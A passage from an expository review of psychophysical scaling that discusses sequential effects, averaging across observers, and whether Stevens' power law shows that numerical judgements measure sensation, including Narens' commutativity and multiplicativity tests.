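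This habit can badly distort an exponent if an experimenter combines different people's first judgements. Among the groups that saw each set first, the average judgement was 1.2 for the small set and 14 for the large set. The line joining these averages has a slope of only 0.39, whereas the slopes within the two sets were 0.67 and 0.57. Poulton's remedy for transfer bias, using a separate group for each condition, would therefore introduce a distortion of its own.

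Foley and colleagues reported group averages rather than each student's line, but the variation among students can be estimated from their significance test. Within a group, the standard deviation of students' average answers was a factor of about two and a half, roughly the same as the difference between the groups. If the logarithms of those averages were normally distributed, a student who began with small triangles would have a higher average answer than one who began with large triangles about three times in four.

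Foley and colleagues also re-examined Zwislocki and Goodman's graphs. The average number listeners gave an 80-decibel sound appeared to range from about 17 to about 80, depending on which sound came first. Zwislocki and Goodman had described the effect of the first sound as small. In another of their experiments, the slopes for soft sounds were 0.70 to 0.79 among listeners who began with those sounds, and 0.60 among listeners who began with louder ones. These values are approximate because Foley and colleagues read them off published curves.

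Zwislocki defended the method in 1983 by arguing that even physical laws hold only under specified conditions. He concluded that finding one set of conditions that produces an absolute scale is enough to show that such a scale is achievable, and that failures under other conditions do not refute this. Foley and colleagues replied by citing Stevens, who wrote in 1951 that a law would not be worth much if it worked only in Europe or "only for objects larger than elephants". Zwislocki's argument is sound in principle, but the triangle experiments followed the recommended conditions closely, and Zwislocki and Goodman's own data appear to contain the same effect.

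### The previous trial and older ones

Listeners tend to give a medium-loud tone a higher number after a loud tone than after a soft one. Psychologists call this assimilation. Tones about two to six trials back often have the opposite effect, called contrast, so a run of loud tones in that range tends to lower the number.

Lockhead and King (1983), in *A Memory Model of Sequential Effects in Scaling Tasks*, explain both effects through memory. Suppose tones have strengths from 1 to 10, recent tones were all at 7, the last one was a 4 and the current one is a 2. If the listener's impression of each tone shifts a fifth of the way towards the memory of the tone before it, the listener remembers the 4 as 4.6 and registers the 2 as about 2.5. The listener also compares the recent tones with the average for the whole experiment and, because they were louder, lowers the answer a little, perhaps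 to 2.4. Lockhead and King suggest that people make this adjustment because they realize that their scale has shifted, either from feedback or from their own sense of which answers they have been neglecting.

Among four people who gave magnitude estimates with feedback, the current tone had a weight of slightly more than 1, the previous answer had a weight of 0.16 to 0.41, and the average of the five tones before that had a weight of −0.06 to −0.08. Contrast with earlier tones is therefore much weaker than assimilation to the previous answer, though it lasts longer.

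In Lockhead and King's main experiment, two listeners heard tones between 51 and 80 decibels in random order and reported the ratio of each tone's loudness to that of the tone just before. When a tone repeats exactly, the right answer is 1 under any psychophysical law. The average answer for repeated tones ranged from 0.3 at 52 decibels to 2.35 at 74 decibels. Lockhead and King propose that the memory of a soft tone is pulled up towards the louder tones before it, so its repetition seems softer than the original. Each tone repeated only about four times, so the extreme figures are partly due to chance, but answers to repeated tones clearly rose with intensity (the correlation was 0.60).

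Averaged over all repetitions, the answers were close to 1. Lockhead and King concluded that equal stimulus ratios give equal response ratios only on average, whereas under Stevens' law they should do so in each judgement, apart from random error.

Presenting stimuli in random order does not necessarily cancel assimilation. The softest tone in a set nearly always follows a louder one, so the average answer to it is too high. The loudest tone nearly always follows a softer one, so the average answer to it is too low. Lockhead and King think this produces the pull towards the middle that Poulton called contraction bias.

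### A regression model of successive answers

DeCarlo and Cross (1990), in *Sequential Effects in Magnitude Scaling*, extended the usual log-log line to include the previous trial. For the answer Rₜ on trial t, their model is

log Rₜ = β₀ + β₁ log Sₜ + β₂ log Sₜ₋₁ + ρeₜ₋₁ + uₜ.

The first two terms on the right are Stevens' law, with β₁ as the exponent. The coefficient β₂ measures the effect of the previous stimulus and is positive for assimilation. The previous trial's error, eₜ₋₁, is how far that trial's answer was above or below the value predicted from the stimuli alone. The coefficient ρ is the share of that error that carries over to the current trial, and uₜ is new random error.

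DeCarlo and Cross had eight students judge the loudness of 200 tones, from 40 to 88 decibels, in each of two sessions. In one session, they asked the students to judge every tone against a single reference loudness that each student chose. In the other, they asked the students to use only the preceding tone and the number they had given it.

| Reference | Exponent from Stevens' law alone | Exponent from the full model | Pull of previous tone (β₂) | Error carried over (ρ) |
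|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed tone | 0.575 | 0.573 | 0.084 | 0.283 |
| The previous tone | 0.546 | 0.546 | 0.096 | 0.557 |

Telling listeners to use the previous tone as the reference, rather than a fixed one, nearly doubled the carry-over from one answer to the next. If an answer was 20 per cent too high, the next would on average be about 5 per cent too high with a fixed reference and 11 per cent too high with the previous tone as the reference. Carry-over also increased in a second experiment, in which eight other students adjusted the length of a line to match each tone instead of giving numbers.

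Adding the previous trial to the model hardly changes the fitted exponent. The tones came in random order, so the previous tone was almost unrelated to the current one, and leaving it out did not bias the exponent.

How to interpret that slope is less clear. In 1973 Cross had proposed that context acts through the *ratio* of the previous stimulus to the current one. His model is

log Rₜ = β₀ + β₁ log Sₜ + β₂(log Sₜ₋₁ − log Sₜ) + error,

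and collecting the terms in log Sₜ gives it a coefficient of β₁ − β₂. On this version, an ordinary fit underestimates the true exponent by β₂. For the fixed-reference session, the exponent would be 0.573 + 0.084, or about 0.66, instead of 0.57. Both versions fit the answers equally well because they are the same equation with the terms grouped differently, so the regression cannot show which is right. Cross thought that this flattening might explain the regression effect that Stevens and Greenbaum had reported. In three earlier loudness experiments, the estimates of β₂ were 0.055, 0.100 and 0.177, so the possible correction is sometimes large.

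The choice of model can reverse the apparent direction of the effect. Several researchers had included the previous answer in the regression instead of the previous error, and found a negative coefficient for the previous stimulus, which looks like contrast. DeCarlo and Cross showed that this coefficient equals β₂ − ρβ₁. With the fixed-reference values it should be about 0.084 − 0.283 × 0.573, or −0.08, and the fitted value was −0.065. A tone can therefore shift the next answer towards itself and still have a negative coefficient, because errors carry over from one answer to the next.

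DeCarlo and Cross interpret ρ as the weight that people give to the previous trial when they judge. An observer with ρ = 0 would use only a stable reference, such as a remembered tone and its number, and one with ρ = 1 would use only the previous trial. DeCarlo and Cross's listeners used both. In a 1987 experiment by L. M. Ward, the weight also depended on the instructions. The previous answer had a coefficient of 0.39 under Zwislocki and Goodman's absolute magnitude estimation and 0.54 when observers judged ratios between successive stimuli. Absolute magnitude estimation thus seems to weaken the influence of the previous trial without removing it.

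### Whether people judge only relations

Lockhead went much further in *Psychophysical scaling* (1992), concluding that people do not judge amounts of an attribute such as brightness. In his account, they first perceive an object through its differences from its surroundings, and only then assess the feature the experimenter asks about. He noted that an image held perfectly still on the retina disappears, so vision depends on change. In a typical brightness experiment, every light appears against the same background. A light's intensity and its difference from the background therefore rise together, so the experiment cannot show which one observers are judging.

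Stewart, Brown and Chater turned a similar idea into a working model in 2005. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* deals with a simpler task, in which people learn to label each stimulus by its rank, for example 1 to 10 from softest to loudest. For the loudness of tones, their answers convey only about 2.2 bits of information, equivalent to labelling four or five tones without error, even when they can easily tell neighbouring tones apart. Moving the tones further apart helps very little. If people had a stored loudness for each label, well-separated tones should be easy to name. In the model, people have no stored loudnesses and work out each answer from the difference between the current and previous stimulus, together with the correct label for the previous one.

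Stewart and Chater, in *No Unified Scales for Perceptual Magnitudes*, argued against the view that sequential effects are only a bias. In their experiment, twenty students labelled eight tones and eight hisses by loudness. The previous sound influenced answers less when it was of the other type. If this influence merely distorted an accurate absolute judgement, weakening it should have made the answers more accurate. Accuracy instead fell from 36 to 34 per cent, though the drop is small and switching between tones and hisses may have distracted the students.

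In another of their experiments, 32 students heard a tone in one ear and a hiss in the other and chose which was louder. The previous pair affected the choice much as assimilation predicts, but only when each type of sound stayed in the same ear. Stewart and Chater infer that the effect arises early in the auditory pathway, before signals from the two ears combine. That makes it harder to treat assimilation as evidence about how people choose their answers.

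Some evidence also counts against the claim that people keep no long-term record of magnitudes. Lockhead and King describe an experiment in which listeners labelled tones on one day and, without knowing it, heard the whole set shifted by 5 decibels the next. The previous day's scale still affected their answers after 300 trials with feedback, so they must have remembered something about the old tones overnight. Magnitude estimation is also hard to explain this way because it usually provides no feedback. If observers relied only on the last trial, each error would pass in full to the next answer and the numbers would wander without limit. DeCarlo and Cross found an average carry-over of only 0.557, even when they told people to use only the last trial. A mixture of short-term and long-term references fits these results better than either alone.

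Relative judgement would not by itself rule out a power law. A listener could multiply their last number by the ratio of the new sound pressure to the previous one, raised to the power 0.6. The averages would then follow Stevens' law even if the listener stored no loudness values. The law therefore describes the averages equally well whether people report the loudness of each sound or only how it relates to another sound.

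Researchers who want to measure the senses can therefore treat sequential effects as noise. Stevens presented his stimuli in irregular order and averaged over many judgements. In 1972 the psychologist David Krantz argued that it matters little which earlier pair an observer uses as a reference, provided the resulting match is the same. The loudness data largely support this view, since changing the reference greatly altered the carry-over but barely changed the average exponent. But averaging cannot show whether assimilation has flattened the slope. It also does not remove the effect of the first stimuli, because each observer starts the experiment only once. An experimenter can start different people at different points in the range, but the average then depends on the mixture of starting points.

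## How averaging over observers affects the fitted law

Stevens began averaging observers' numerical judgments in the summer of 1953. He later recalled having "no assurance that it would be proper", but his first few observers agreed well enough to convince him that the method was promising. Bernasconi and Seri (2016), in *What are we estimating when we fit Stevens' power law?*, quote this recollection and note that he paid much less attention to how observers differed. His law is supposed to describe how a person's sensations grow, but most of his evidence came from group averages, which can follow a power law even if no individual's judgments do.

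### Curves that average to a straight line

A power law with an exponent of 0.6 is the straight line log R = 0.6x, where x is the logarithm of intensity. Suppose one observer's answers instead follow log R = 0.6x + 0.05x² and another's follow log R = 0.6x − 0.05x². Averaging the logarithms cancels the squared terms and leaves exactly 0.6x.

| Intensity | First observer | Second observer | Geometric mean |
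|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 25 | 10 | 15.8 |
| 1,000 | 178 | 22 | 63 |

Each successive tenfold increase in intensity multiplies the first observer's number by a larger factor (4.5, 5.6, then 7.1) and the second observer's by a smaller one (3.5, 2.8, then 2.2). The geometric mean grows by the same factor every time, so a researcher who saw only the mean would report a power law that neither observer follows.

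If every observer's curve has the form log R = a + bx + cx², where R is the response and x is the log of stimulus intensity, the average curve has the same form, and its coefficients are the averages of the observers' coefficients. The average curve is therefore a straight line whenever the values of c average to zero, which can happen because c is zero for every observer or because positive values for some observers cancel negative values for others.

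If every observer follows a power law, averaging the logarithms of their estimates preserves it. Each observer's estimates form a straight line on a log-log plot, and the average of straight lines is also straight, so the geometric mean is a power function whose exponent is the mean of the individual exponents. For example, exponents of 0.4 and 0.8 give 0.6. Other averages may not preserve the power law. The arithmetic mean of S⁰·⁴ and S⁰·⁸ bends upwards on a log-log plot, from a slope of 0.60 at an intensity of 1 to 0.78 at 1,000, because the second observer's larger numbers increasingly dominate. The median can have kinks, since the middle observer at one intensity may not be the middle observer at another.

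### Individual observers' curves

In 1963, Pradhan and Hoffman examined individual curves for lifted weights. Six people judged nine weights, 20 times each, across two ranges and five spacings. With the wider range, many of the individual curves departed reliably from a power law. The group's curve was closer to a power law than any of these and did not depart reliably from one. Pradhan and Hoffman concluded that the power function was "an artifact of grouping". With the narrower range, where departures are harder to detect, none of the individual curves departed reliably from a power law.

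Averaging is meant to remove personal quirks around a common law. Stevens could have said that bends in different directions are such quirks, but this defence is weaker if people's curves bend the same way. Bernasconi and Seri found some signs of a shared pattern when they digitised the graphs from a 1965 study by Luce and Mo, in which individuals compared weights or sounds with a fixed standard. Each point was an average of 100 judgements. The curves varied a lot, but they generally became less steep as stimuli approached the standard from below. Just above the standard, most became steeper again, and some then flattened at higher stimulus levels.

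A bend at the standard probably comes from the procedure, since the experimenter chose the standard arbitrarily. Green and Luce (1974), in *Variability of magnitude estimates*, also saw a disturbance there in all six of their listeners, who judged 20 tones between 32.5 and 80 decibels. But when they removed the standard in a second experiment, the curves still departed systematically from power functions.

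The departures in the first experiment were as large as 5 decibels. With an exponent of 0.3 for sound energy, a 5-decibel error corresponds to a number 41 per cent too high. Green and Luce nevertheless described the curves as roughly power functions, which seems a fair summary. Teghtsoonian likewise wrote in 1973 that there was considerable evidence for the power relation in individuals.

The exponents varied more than the shapes of the curves, ranging from 0.15 to 0.55 for sound energy across the six listeners. Over the full set of tones, the lowest exponent corresponds to a response range of about 5 to 1 and the highest to about 410 to 1. Without a standard, the exponents ranged from 0.18 to 0.35. Marks and Joseph Stevens had also found, in 1966, that individual exponents could differ by a factor of at least two under identical conditions. An exponent of 0.3 may therefore be a reasonable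 average for loudness but badly wrong for a particular listener.

Green and Luce thought these differences in people's exponents were no more interesting than differences in height, unless the same people had high exponents for several senses. Such a correlation would suggest that some people use a wider range of numbers than others. In 1974 they knew of only one study that had looked for it. In the meantime, they advised researchers not to average over observers unless they were quite sure of the form of the individual curves.

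### What a fitted exponent estimates

Bernasconi and Seri asked what the slope of a fitted line means when the true curve is not straight. They start from a model by R. Duncan Luce and Louis Narens in which people may distort both the stimuli and the numbers:

ψ(S) / ψ(S*) = W(p).

Here S is the stimulus, S* is the standard and p is the ratio the observer reports. The function ψ turns physical intensity into sensation, and W describes how the observer uses numbers. Stevens' law is the special case in which ψ is a power function and W(p) = p.

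For a given standard, the two functions together determine the observer's average log response at each log intensity, f(x). The least-squares exponent is then

n = Cov(f(x), x) / Var(x).

The variance measures how spread out the stimuli are on the logarithmic axis, and the covariance measures how strongly f(x) rises with x across them. If f is a straight line, n is its slope for any choice of stimuli, but if f is curved, n depends on which stimuli are used. For example, the second observer in the table has an exponent of 0.5 for evenly spaced stimuli with x between 0 and 2, but 0.4 for x between 1 and 3. In general, n is close to the slope of the true curve at the average x, with a correction that depends on the curve's shape and how the stimuli are distributed.

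Bernasconi and Seri use this formula to explain three familiar findings: that the exponent depends on the position of the standard, that it falls as the stimulus range widens, and that averages over observers fit a power law better than individual observers' data do.

The explanation for the standard's effect on the exponent relies on the finding that individual curves tend to be steeper below the standard than above it. If the standard is slightly above the middle of the set, the average stimulus lies on the steeper part and the exponent is high. If the standard is near the bottom, most stimuli lie on the flatter part and the exponent is lower. But this doesn't explain very well why a standard near the top also tends to lower the exponent, since most stimuli would then lie on the steeper part.

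The explanation of the range effect is weaker. Bernasconi and Seri point out that a straight line usually fits a short stretch of a curve better than a long one. The exponent equals the correlation between f(x) and x multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations, so a poorer fit lowers it. However, the correlations in Luce and Mo's data were between 0.95 and 1.00, so this factor alone could change the exponent by only about 5 per cent. In the loudness experiment by Ward, Armstrong and Golestani, the exponent for the same six tones fell by a third when the surrounding range widened. A fixed curve would have given the same exponent both times, because the calculation used identical stimuli.

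There is also less evidence of a range effect in individuals than in groups. Pradhan and Hoffman's individual results do not seem to show one, but Green, Luce and Smith described a slight but systematic effect in 1980. Bernasconi and Seri caution that few studies have reported individual data.

Their account of averaging is the most convincing of the three. The formula for n still holds for a group if f is the average of the observers' curves. All the observers' curves rise with intensity, but they depart from a straight line in partly different ways, so averaging shrinks the departures more than the overall rise. In Green and Luce's first experiment, the correlation between log response and log intensity ranged from 0.981 to 0.997 for individuals and was 0.998 for the average response. The share of variance not explained by the line fell from about 2.2 per cent for a typical listener to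 0.4 per cent for the average, which is roughly the reduction expected if the six listeners' departures were unrelated.

Some of the curvature was common to most of the listeners and remained after averaging. The slope decreased over most of the range for all but one listener, and it also decreased in the average, even though a line through the averaged points gave a correlation of 0.998. When Bernasconi and Seri instead fitted one line to all 120 individual points, the correlation was only 0.844 because the listeners' exponents differed so much.

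They also checked their formula by fitting separate lines to groups of six neighbouring tones. The slopes closely matched those of a smooth curve through all the data. But the smoothing method also fits local lines, so the agreement confirms the algebra more than it supports the theory of judgement.

### Why a close fit is weak evidence for a power law

A high correlation on a log-log plot shows that responses rise steadily with the stimulus, but it is a poor test of whether they follow a power law. The first two observers in the table have correlations of 0.998 and 0.995, although the slope rises from 0.6 to 0.9 for one and falls from 0.6 to 0.3 for the other.

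Even a listener who followed Fechner's law could appear to follow a power law. Suppose this listener hears tones 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70 decibels above the threshold and gives them the numbers 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The correlation between the logarithms of these numbers and the decibels is 0.992, and every point is within 5 per cent of the fitted line. Ten of the 12 individual correlations from Luce and Mo's experiments were between 0.985 and 0.995. Fechner's law does not explain real loudness judgements well in this range, since it would give an exponent for energy of only about 0.09, but the correlation alone would not reveal this.

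Checking for a pattern in the points' deviations from the line is a better test, but it needs precise points. According to Green and Luce, one listener's judgements of the same tone typically have a standard deviation of 20 to 30 per cent of their mean. If the judgements are independent and their standard deviation is 25 per cent, the standard error is about 18 per cent for the average of two judgements and 2.5 per cent for the average of 100. A 5 per cent bend would be detectable with 100 judgements but not with two, so experiments with only one or two judgements per stimulus could not reject a power law for individuals.

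Averaging over repeated judgements also raises the correlation. *Achieving across-laboratory replicability in psychophysical scaling* plots single responses from individual listeners in four laboratories. For several listeners, the squared correlation was below 0.67, the experimenters' rule of thumb for an acceptable fit. Scatter can lower the correlation this much even if the underlying curve is a power law, so a low value is not good evidence against the law either.

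Kornbrot (2016), in *Human Psychophysical Functions, an Update*, recommends two changes to the usual analysis: adding a threshold to the power law, as some of Stevens' colleagues had done, and fitting the power function to the numbers directly instead of fitting a line to their logarithms. For judgements of duration and roughness, the three-parameter law with a threshold fitted better than several alternatives, and for duration its parameter values differed noticeably from those of the simple law. Bernasconi and Seri report that Kornbrot found 193 publications from 2000 to 2013 with "magnitude estimation" in the title, only two of which had fitted anything more general than Stevens' law.

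The argument for including a threshold is stronger than that for direct fitting. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Time Perception and Depressive Realism*, Kornbrot, Msetfi and Grimwood (2013) had students estimate and produce durations of 2 to 65 seconds, and fitted each student's judgements separately. Adding a threshold improved the fit considerably, even after a penalty for the extra parameter. For the simple law, direct fitting did better than fitting the logarithms, but it was not reliably better once the equation included a threshold.

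Direct fitting also gives large responses much more influence. If a curve misses responses of 10 and 1,000 by 10 per cent each, the squared errors are 1 and 10,000. On logarithmic axes the two errors count equally, which makes more sense if people's errors are proportional to the size of their responses. Data from Kornbrot and colleagues suggest that they are, because the students' errors were roughly normally distributed when expressed as logarithms of ratios but far from normal in seconds.

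The evidence for the threshold also has limits. Each student judged only five durations per task, so a curve with three parameters was unlikely to fit badly. The experimenters also excluded seven of the 46 students because their judgments did not fit a straight line well enough on logarithmic axes, which may have removed some of the people who departed furthest from a power law. Poulton noted in 1968 that the fitted threshold can be higher than the weakest stimulus a person can detect, in which case it mainly straightens the line.

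Researchers can use simulations to check in advance whether an experiment could distinguish between two curves. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2026), in *Psychometric functions for temporal discrimination*, did this for tasks in which people tell durations apart. They generated artificial data from one curve, fitted both that curve and a competing one, and looked for designs in which the true curve fitted substantially better. The same approach would suit magnitude estimation, as long as the simulation treats observers separately, because an experiment with 50 observers and two judgements per stimulus can estimate the group's curve quite precisely while revealing almost nothing about each observer's curve.

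## Whether a power law shows that numbers measure sensation

Even if every observer's numbers followed a power law exactly, they might not measure sensation. The experimenter sees only the stimulus and the number, not how the stimulus produces a sensation or how the observer turns that sensation into a number. Many combinations of these two stages give the same straight line on a log-log plot.

### Two stages and one straight line

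Let ψ stand for the strength of a sensation. Stevens assumed that ψ = kSⁿ and that observers report it faithfully, so R = ψ. Suppose instead that sensation follows Fechner's law, ψ = K ln(S/S₀), and that the response function is exponential, R = A exp(bψ). Substituting the first equation into the second gives

R = A exp(bK ln(S/S₀)) = A(S/S₀)ᵇᴷ,

which is a power law with exponent bK. If K is 0.5 and b is 1.2, the exponent is 0.6, the usual value for loudness. For this listener, every tenfold increase in sound pressure adds the same amount of loudness. Their numbers nevertheless match those of a listener for whom each increase makes the sound four times as loud.

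People tend to take larger steps between numbers as the numbers get larger, so it is plausible that the numbers they report grow exponentially with sensation. The numbers could also grow as a power of sensation, in which case sensation could follow a power law with a different exponent from the one fitted to the numbers.

Psychologists noticed this problem soon after Stevens published his law. Fred Attneave separated the two stages in 1962, and Donald MacKay in 1963 and Michel Treisman in 1964 argued that logarithmic sensation was compatible with Stevens' results. Also in 1964, Gösta Ekman published an article called *Is the power law a special case of Fechner's law?*

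Narens (2006) explains in *Symmetry, direct measurement, and Torgerson's conjecture* that the same ambiguity was already present in Plateau's experiment with the eight artists. The artists painted nearly identical midway greys, although they worked in different light. Plateau assumed that each had made the ratio of white to grey feel equal to the ratio of grey to black, and derived a power law from this. If the artists had equalised the two differences instead, the same greys would have supported Fechner. Plateau seems to have known this, because he wrote in a footnote that constant ratios seemed to him "more rational".

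### Matching two logarithmic senses

Cross-modality matching removes numbers from the experiment, but it cannot settle the question either. Suppose that the felt force of a grip is A ln(F/F₀) and the brightness of a light is B ln(L/L₀). When an observer makes the two equal,

A ln(F/F₀) = B ln(L/L₀), so F/F₀ = (L/L₀)ᴮᐟᴬ.

If two senses respond logarithmically to stimulus intensity, with constants A and B, matches between them still follow a power law. With A = 1.7 and B = 0.33, the exponent is B/A, or 0.19, the same value Stevens predicted from his own exponents. For ten logarithmic senses, ten constants would also be enough to predict the matches for all 45 pairs.

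More generally, suppose that sensation is an increasing function g of Sⁿ, where n differs between senses but g does not. Two sensations are then equal whenever their values of Sⁿ are equal, so g does not affect which stimuli match. Under Stevens' law g leaves Sⁿ unchanged, while under Fechner's law g is a logarithm, since ln Sⁿ = n ln S.

If grip followed a power law and brightness a logarithmic one, matches between them would satisfy F¹·⁷ = B ln(L/L₀), which is a curve on a log-log plot. Stevens' matches fell close to a straight line, so they are good evidence that the senses follow laws of the same form, but they don't show which form it is.

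If the felt intensity of a tone and the felt size of a number both grow logarithmically, an observer who matches numbers to tones will produce a power law. A defender of Stevens could object that it would be an unlikely coincidence for an exponential response function to cancel a logarithmic sense, but on this account the exponential function follows from how people perceive numbers. MacKay suggested a related mechanism, in which the brain judges an incoming signal by generating another to match it.

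### The choice of physical variable

David Weiss argued in *The impossible dream of Fechner and Stevens* (1981) that the search for one true psychophysical law is futile because the exponent depends on how the experimenter measures the stimulus. For example, the exponent for a projected square is 0.7 when the stimulus is its area and 1.4 when the stimulus is the length of a side. Apparent size therefore grows more slowly than the square's area but faster than the length of its side.

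Comparisons between senses have the same weakness. The electrical power of a shock is proportional to the square of the current if the skin's resistance stays constant, so Stevens' exponent of 3.5 for current becomes 1.75 for power. His exponent for brightness is 0.33, so measuring shock by power instead of current reduces the ratio between the two exponents from more than ten to about five, even though that choice has nothing to do with either sense.

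These changes preserve the power law, because each physical measure is a power of the other. Switching from sound pressure to decibels does not, because a power function of pressure is an exponential function of decibels. Nothing in a listener's judgements favours one variable over the other. Physics does give a sensible reason to prefer pressure, which has a true zero, whereas zero decibels is only an agreed reference level. Weiss's argument applies much less to comparisons that keep the physical variable fixed, such as the change in the exponent for brightness when the eye adapts to light.

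### Judging relations between stimuli

Roger Shepard, building on work by David Krantz, argued in 1981 that observers judge relations between stimuli, not the magnitudes of single sensations. A power law follows from this assumption. Suppose that the perceived relation between two tones depends only on the ratio of their sound pressures, and the perceived relation between two numbers only on their ratio. A listener who matches number relations to tone relations then pairs each pressure ratio x with a number ratio M(x).

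If the second tone has x times the pressure of the first and a third tone has y times the pressure of the second, the third has xy times the pressure of the first. For the listener's numbers to be consistent, M(xy) must equal M(x)M(y), and the only well-behaved functions with this property are powers, M(x) = xⁿ. This argument leaves open whether the perceived relation is a ratio of sensations, a difference between them or something else that depends on the physical ratio.

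An experiment by W. R. Garner in 1954 suggests that many people do not distinguish ratios from differences. Garner asked 18 listeners to set a tone between two others, first to make the two differences in loudness equal and then to make the two ratios equal. Between tones of 1 and 9 sones, the correct settings would be 5 sones for equal differences and 3 sones for equal ratios, about 7 decibels apart. According to Narens, 13 of the 18 listeners chose the same tone both times. The later experiments with dot patterns suggest the same.

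### Doubling, tripling and "six times as loud"

As Bernasconi and Seri note, mathematical psychologists often complained that Stevens had not derived his law or his method from behavioural conditions that experimenters could test separately. In 1996 Louis Narens supplied two such conditions, both for magnitude production with instructions such as "make this tone twice as loud as that one".

The first condition, commutativity, is that doubling the loudness of a tone and then tripling the result should lead to the same level as tripling first and then doubling. The second, multiplicativity, is that doubling and then tripling should lead to the same level as a single instruction to make the tone six times as loud. Commutativity holds if each instruction multiplies loudness by its own fixed factor, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. Multiplicativity also requires W(2) × W(3)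 = W(6), where W(p) is the factor by which loudness actually grows when the listener tries to make a tone p times as loud.

A listener can easily pass one test and fail the other. Suppose that W(2) = 1.7, W(3) = 2.4 and W(6) = 4.5. The table shows the increase in level this listener would choose if loudness had an exponent of 0.6 for sound pressure. The last two columns describe the same choices in other ways.

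| Instruction | Increase in level (decibels) | Loudness factor, exponent 0.6 | Loudness factor, exponent 1.2 | Loudness added, if logarithmic (one unit per 10 decibels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as loud | 7.7 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 0.77 |
| Three times as loud | 12.7 | 2.4 | 5.8 | 1.27 |
| Twice, then three times | 20.4 | 4.08 | 16.6 | 2.04 |
| Three times, then twice | 20.4 | 4.08 | 16.6 | 2.04 |
| Six times as loud | 21.8 | 4.5 | 20.3 | 2.18 |

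The two orders agree, so this listener passes the commutativity test. But 4.08 is less than 4.5, so the listener fails the multiplicativity test.

Ellermeier and Faulhammer (2000) ran both tests on themselves and eight students, using 1,000-hertz tones that in most cases started at 40 or 55 decibels. The listeners made each kind of adjustment 15 times, with the instructions in random order. Commutativity held in 17 of 19 tests. Multiplicativity failed in 16 of those 17 cases.

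One typical listener, starting from 40 decibels, reached 86.5 and 86.9 decibels by the two-step routes, but only 81.9 when asked for a sound six times as loud. On average, the two-step settings were about 5 decibels higher than the direct ones, whereas in the invented example they were lower. They were even 3.5 to 4 decibels higher than the settings for "seven times as loud".

Measurement error does not easily explain the failure of multiplicativity. Two adjustments might overshoot more than a single adjustment because each adds its own error. To test this, Ellermeier and Faulhammer had two listeners first match the tone's loudness and then make the result six times as loud. The extra step raised the final setting by 0.3 to 1.6 decibels, too little to account for the gap of 2.8 to 5.2 decibels.

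The evidence for commutativity is less precise. An average of 15 adjustments had a typical standard error of 0.88 decibels, so the two orders would usually have to differ by about 2.5 decibels for the difference to be detectable. The listeners' settings were commutative to within a couple of decibels, which is close enough to distinguish this result from the 5-decibel failure.

M. Peißner found similar results for brightness by having observers adjust circles on a computer screen. Commutativity held for 8 of 11 observers, and multiplicativity failed for 9 of the 10 tested for it. In *Examining the validity of numerical ratios in loudness fractionation*, Zimmer (2005) asked listeners to make tones one half, one third and one sixth as loud. Narens reports that commutativity again held and multiplicativity failed. Turning sounds down avoids the upper safety limit that had led Ellermeier and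 Faulhammer to exclude three of their 13 recruits.

Contraction bias may explain the direction of the failures. If listeners pull every adjustment towards the session's average, they will turn the sound up too far for "twice" and "three times" and not far enough for "six times". Doubling the loudness and then tripling it will therefore produce a louder sound than a single "six times" adjustment. In the control experiment, listeners asked to match a tone's loudness also set the level 2 to 3 decibels too high, as this explanation predicts. Ellermeier and Faulhammer suspected that trials calling for large increases had influenced these matches. Stevens might therefore have blamed the failure on a correctable bias, but he would still have had to correct the numbers before treating them as measurements.

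Luce suggested a response function that can describe such failures. For p above 1, it is

ln W(p) = a(ln p)ʰ.

When h is 1, W(p) is pᵃ and multiplicativity holds. When h is less than 1, doubling loudness and then tripling it produces a higher setting than multiplying it by six in one step. If loudness is a power function of sound pressure, an h of about 0.84 reproduces the gap between the typical listener's one-step and two-step settings.

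### What passing the tests would leave open

Under Narens' theory, commutativity means that a ratio scale of loudness exists in principle, even though the listener's number words are not values on that scale. But the table shows that this establishes little about sensation, because raising every loudness and every value of W to the same power leaves the predicted settings unchanged. The exponent can be 0.6, with W(2) = 1.7, or 1.2, with W(2) = 2.9. In Luce's formula, the settings determine h and the ratio of a to n, but not a or n separately.

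Even perfect multiplicativity would not determine the exponent. If W(p) = p², the instructions "twice as loud" and "three times as loud" multiply loudness by 4 and 9, and "six times as loud" multiplies it by 36. The test succeeds because 4 × 9 = 36. An experimenter could halve the exponent for loudness so that the numbers equal the loudness ratios, but the judgements do not require this choice.

The settings are also consistent with both Fechner's law and Stevens' law, as the last column of the table shows. If loudness grows with the logarithm of intensity, listeners could follow each instruction by adding a fixed amount to loudness instead of multiplying it by a fixed factor. The order of the instructions wouldn't matter in either case. A ratio scale also doesn't guarantee a power law. Ellermeier and Faulhammer found exponents of 0.76 for adjustments from 40 decibels and 1.35 for adjustments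 from 55 decibels, which they took as evidence against a single power function for loudness.

In 2003, Ellermeier, Narens and a colleague tested whether ratio and difference judgements give the same result in either order. Suppose a tone has a loudness of 2. Adding 1 and then tripling gives 9, but tripling and then adding 1 gives 7. So if people really judge both differences and ratios of loudness, the order should matter. The listeners doubled or tripled the loudness of tones and also added the difference in loudness between a tone of 50 decibels and one of 58 or 62. For four of the six listeners, the order made no reliable difference. Narens took this to support Torgerson's idea that people perceive only one quantitative relation between stimuli.

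That experiment may not have been sensitive enough to support such a strong conclusion. On the sone scale, starting from 65 decibels, the two orders should differ by only 1.6 to 3.4 decibels, depending on the instructions. If the listeners were about as precise as those in the 2000 experiment, they could easily have missed differences that small. Garner's test was more demanding because equal ratios and equal differences can lie much further apart.

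Experimenters can constrain the exponent further by presenting different sounds to the two ears. In the experiments that Luce and Steingrimsson (2005) describe, listeners judge whether one pair of sounds is at least as loud as another. Suppose a tone of energy S in each ear matches a tone of energy 10S in one ear. If loudness in each ear is proportional to Sⁿ and the two loudnesses add, then 2Sⁿ = (10S)ⁿ, and n is log 2 / log 10, or 0.30. But this result assumes that the loudnesses add. If total loudness is instead the square root of the sum of their squares, the same match gives an exponent of 0.15.

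Luce's theory of 2002 includes a behavioural condition that holds exactly when loudness is a power function, provided the theory's other assumptions are true. Steingrimsson and Luce (2006) tested this condition in *Empirical evaluation of a model of global psychophysical judgments. III*. Just over half of their listeners met it, and a power function was a reasonable approximation for the rest. This is better evidence for a power law than a straight line through magnitude estimates because it doesn't assume that listeners' numbers directly measure loudness, although it still depends on a theory of how sounds at the two ears combine.

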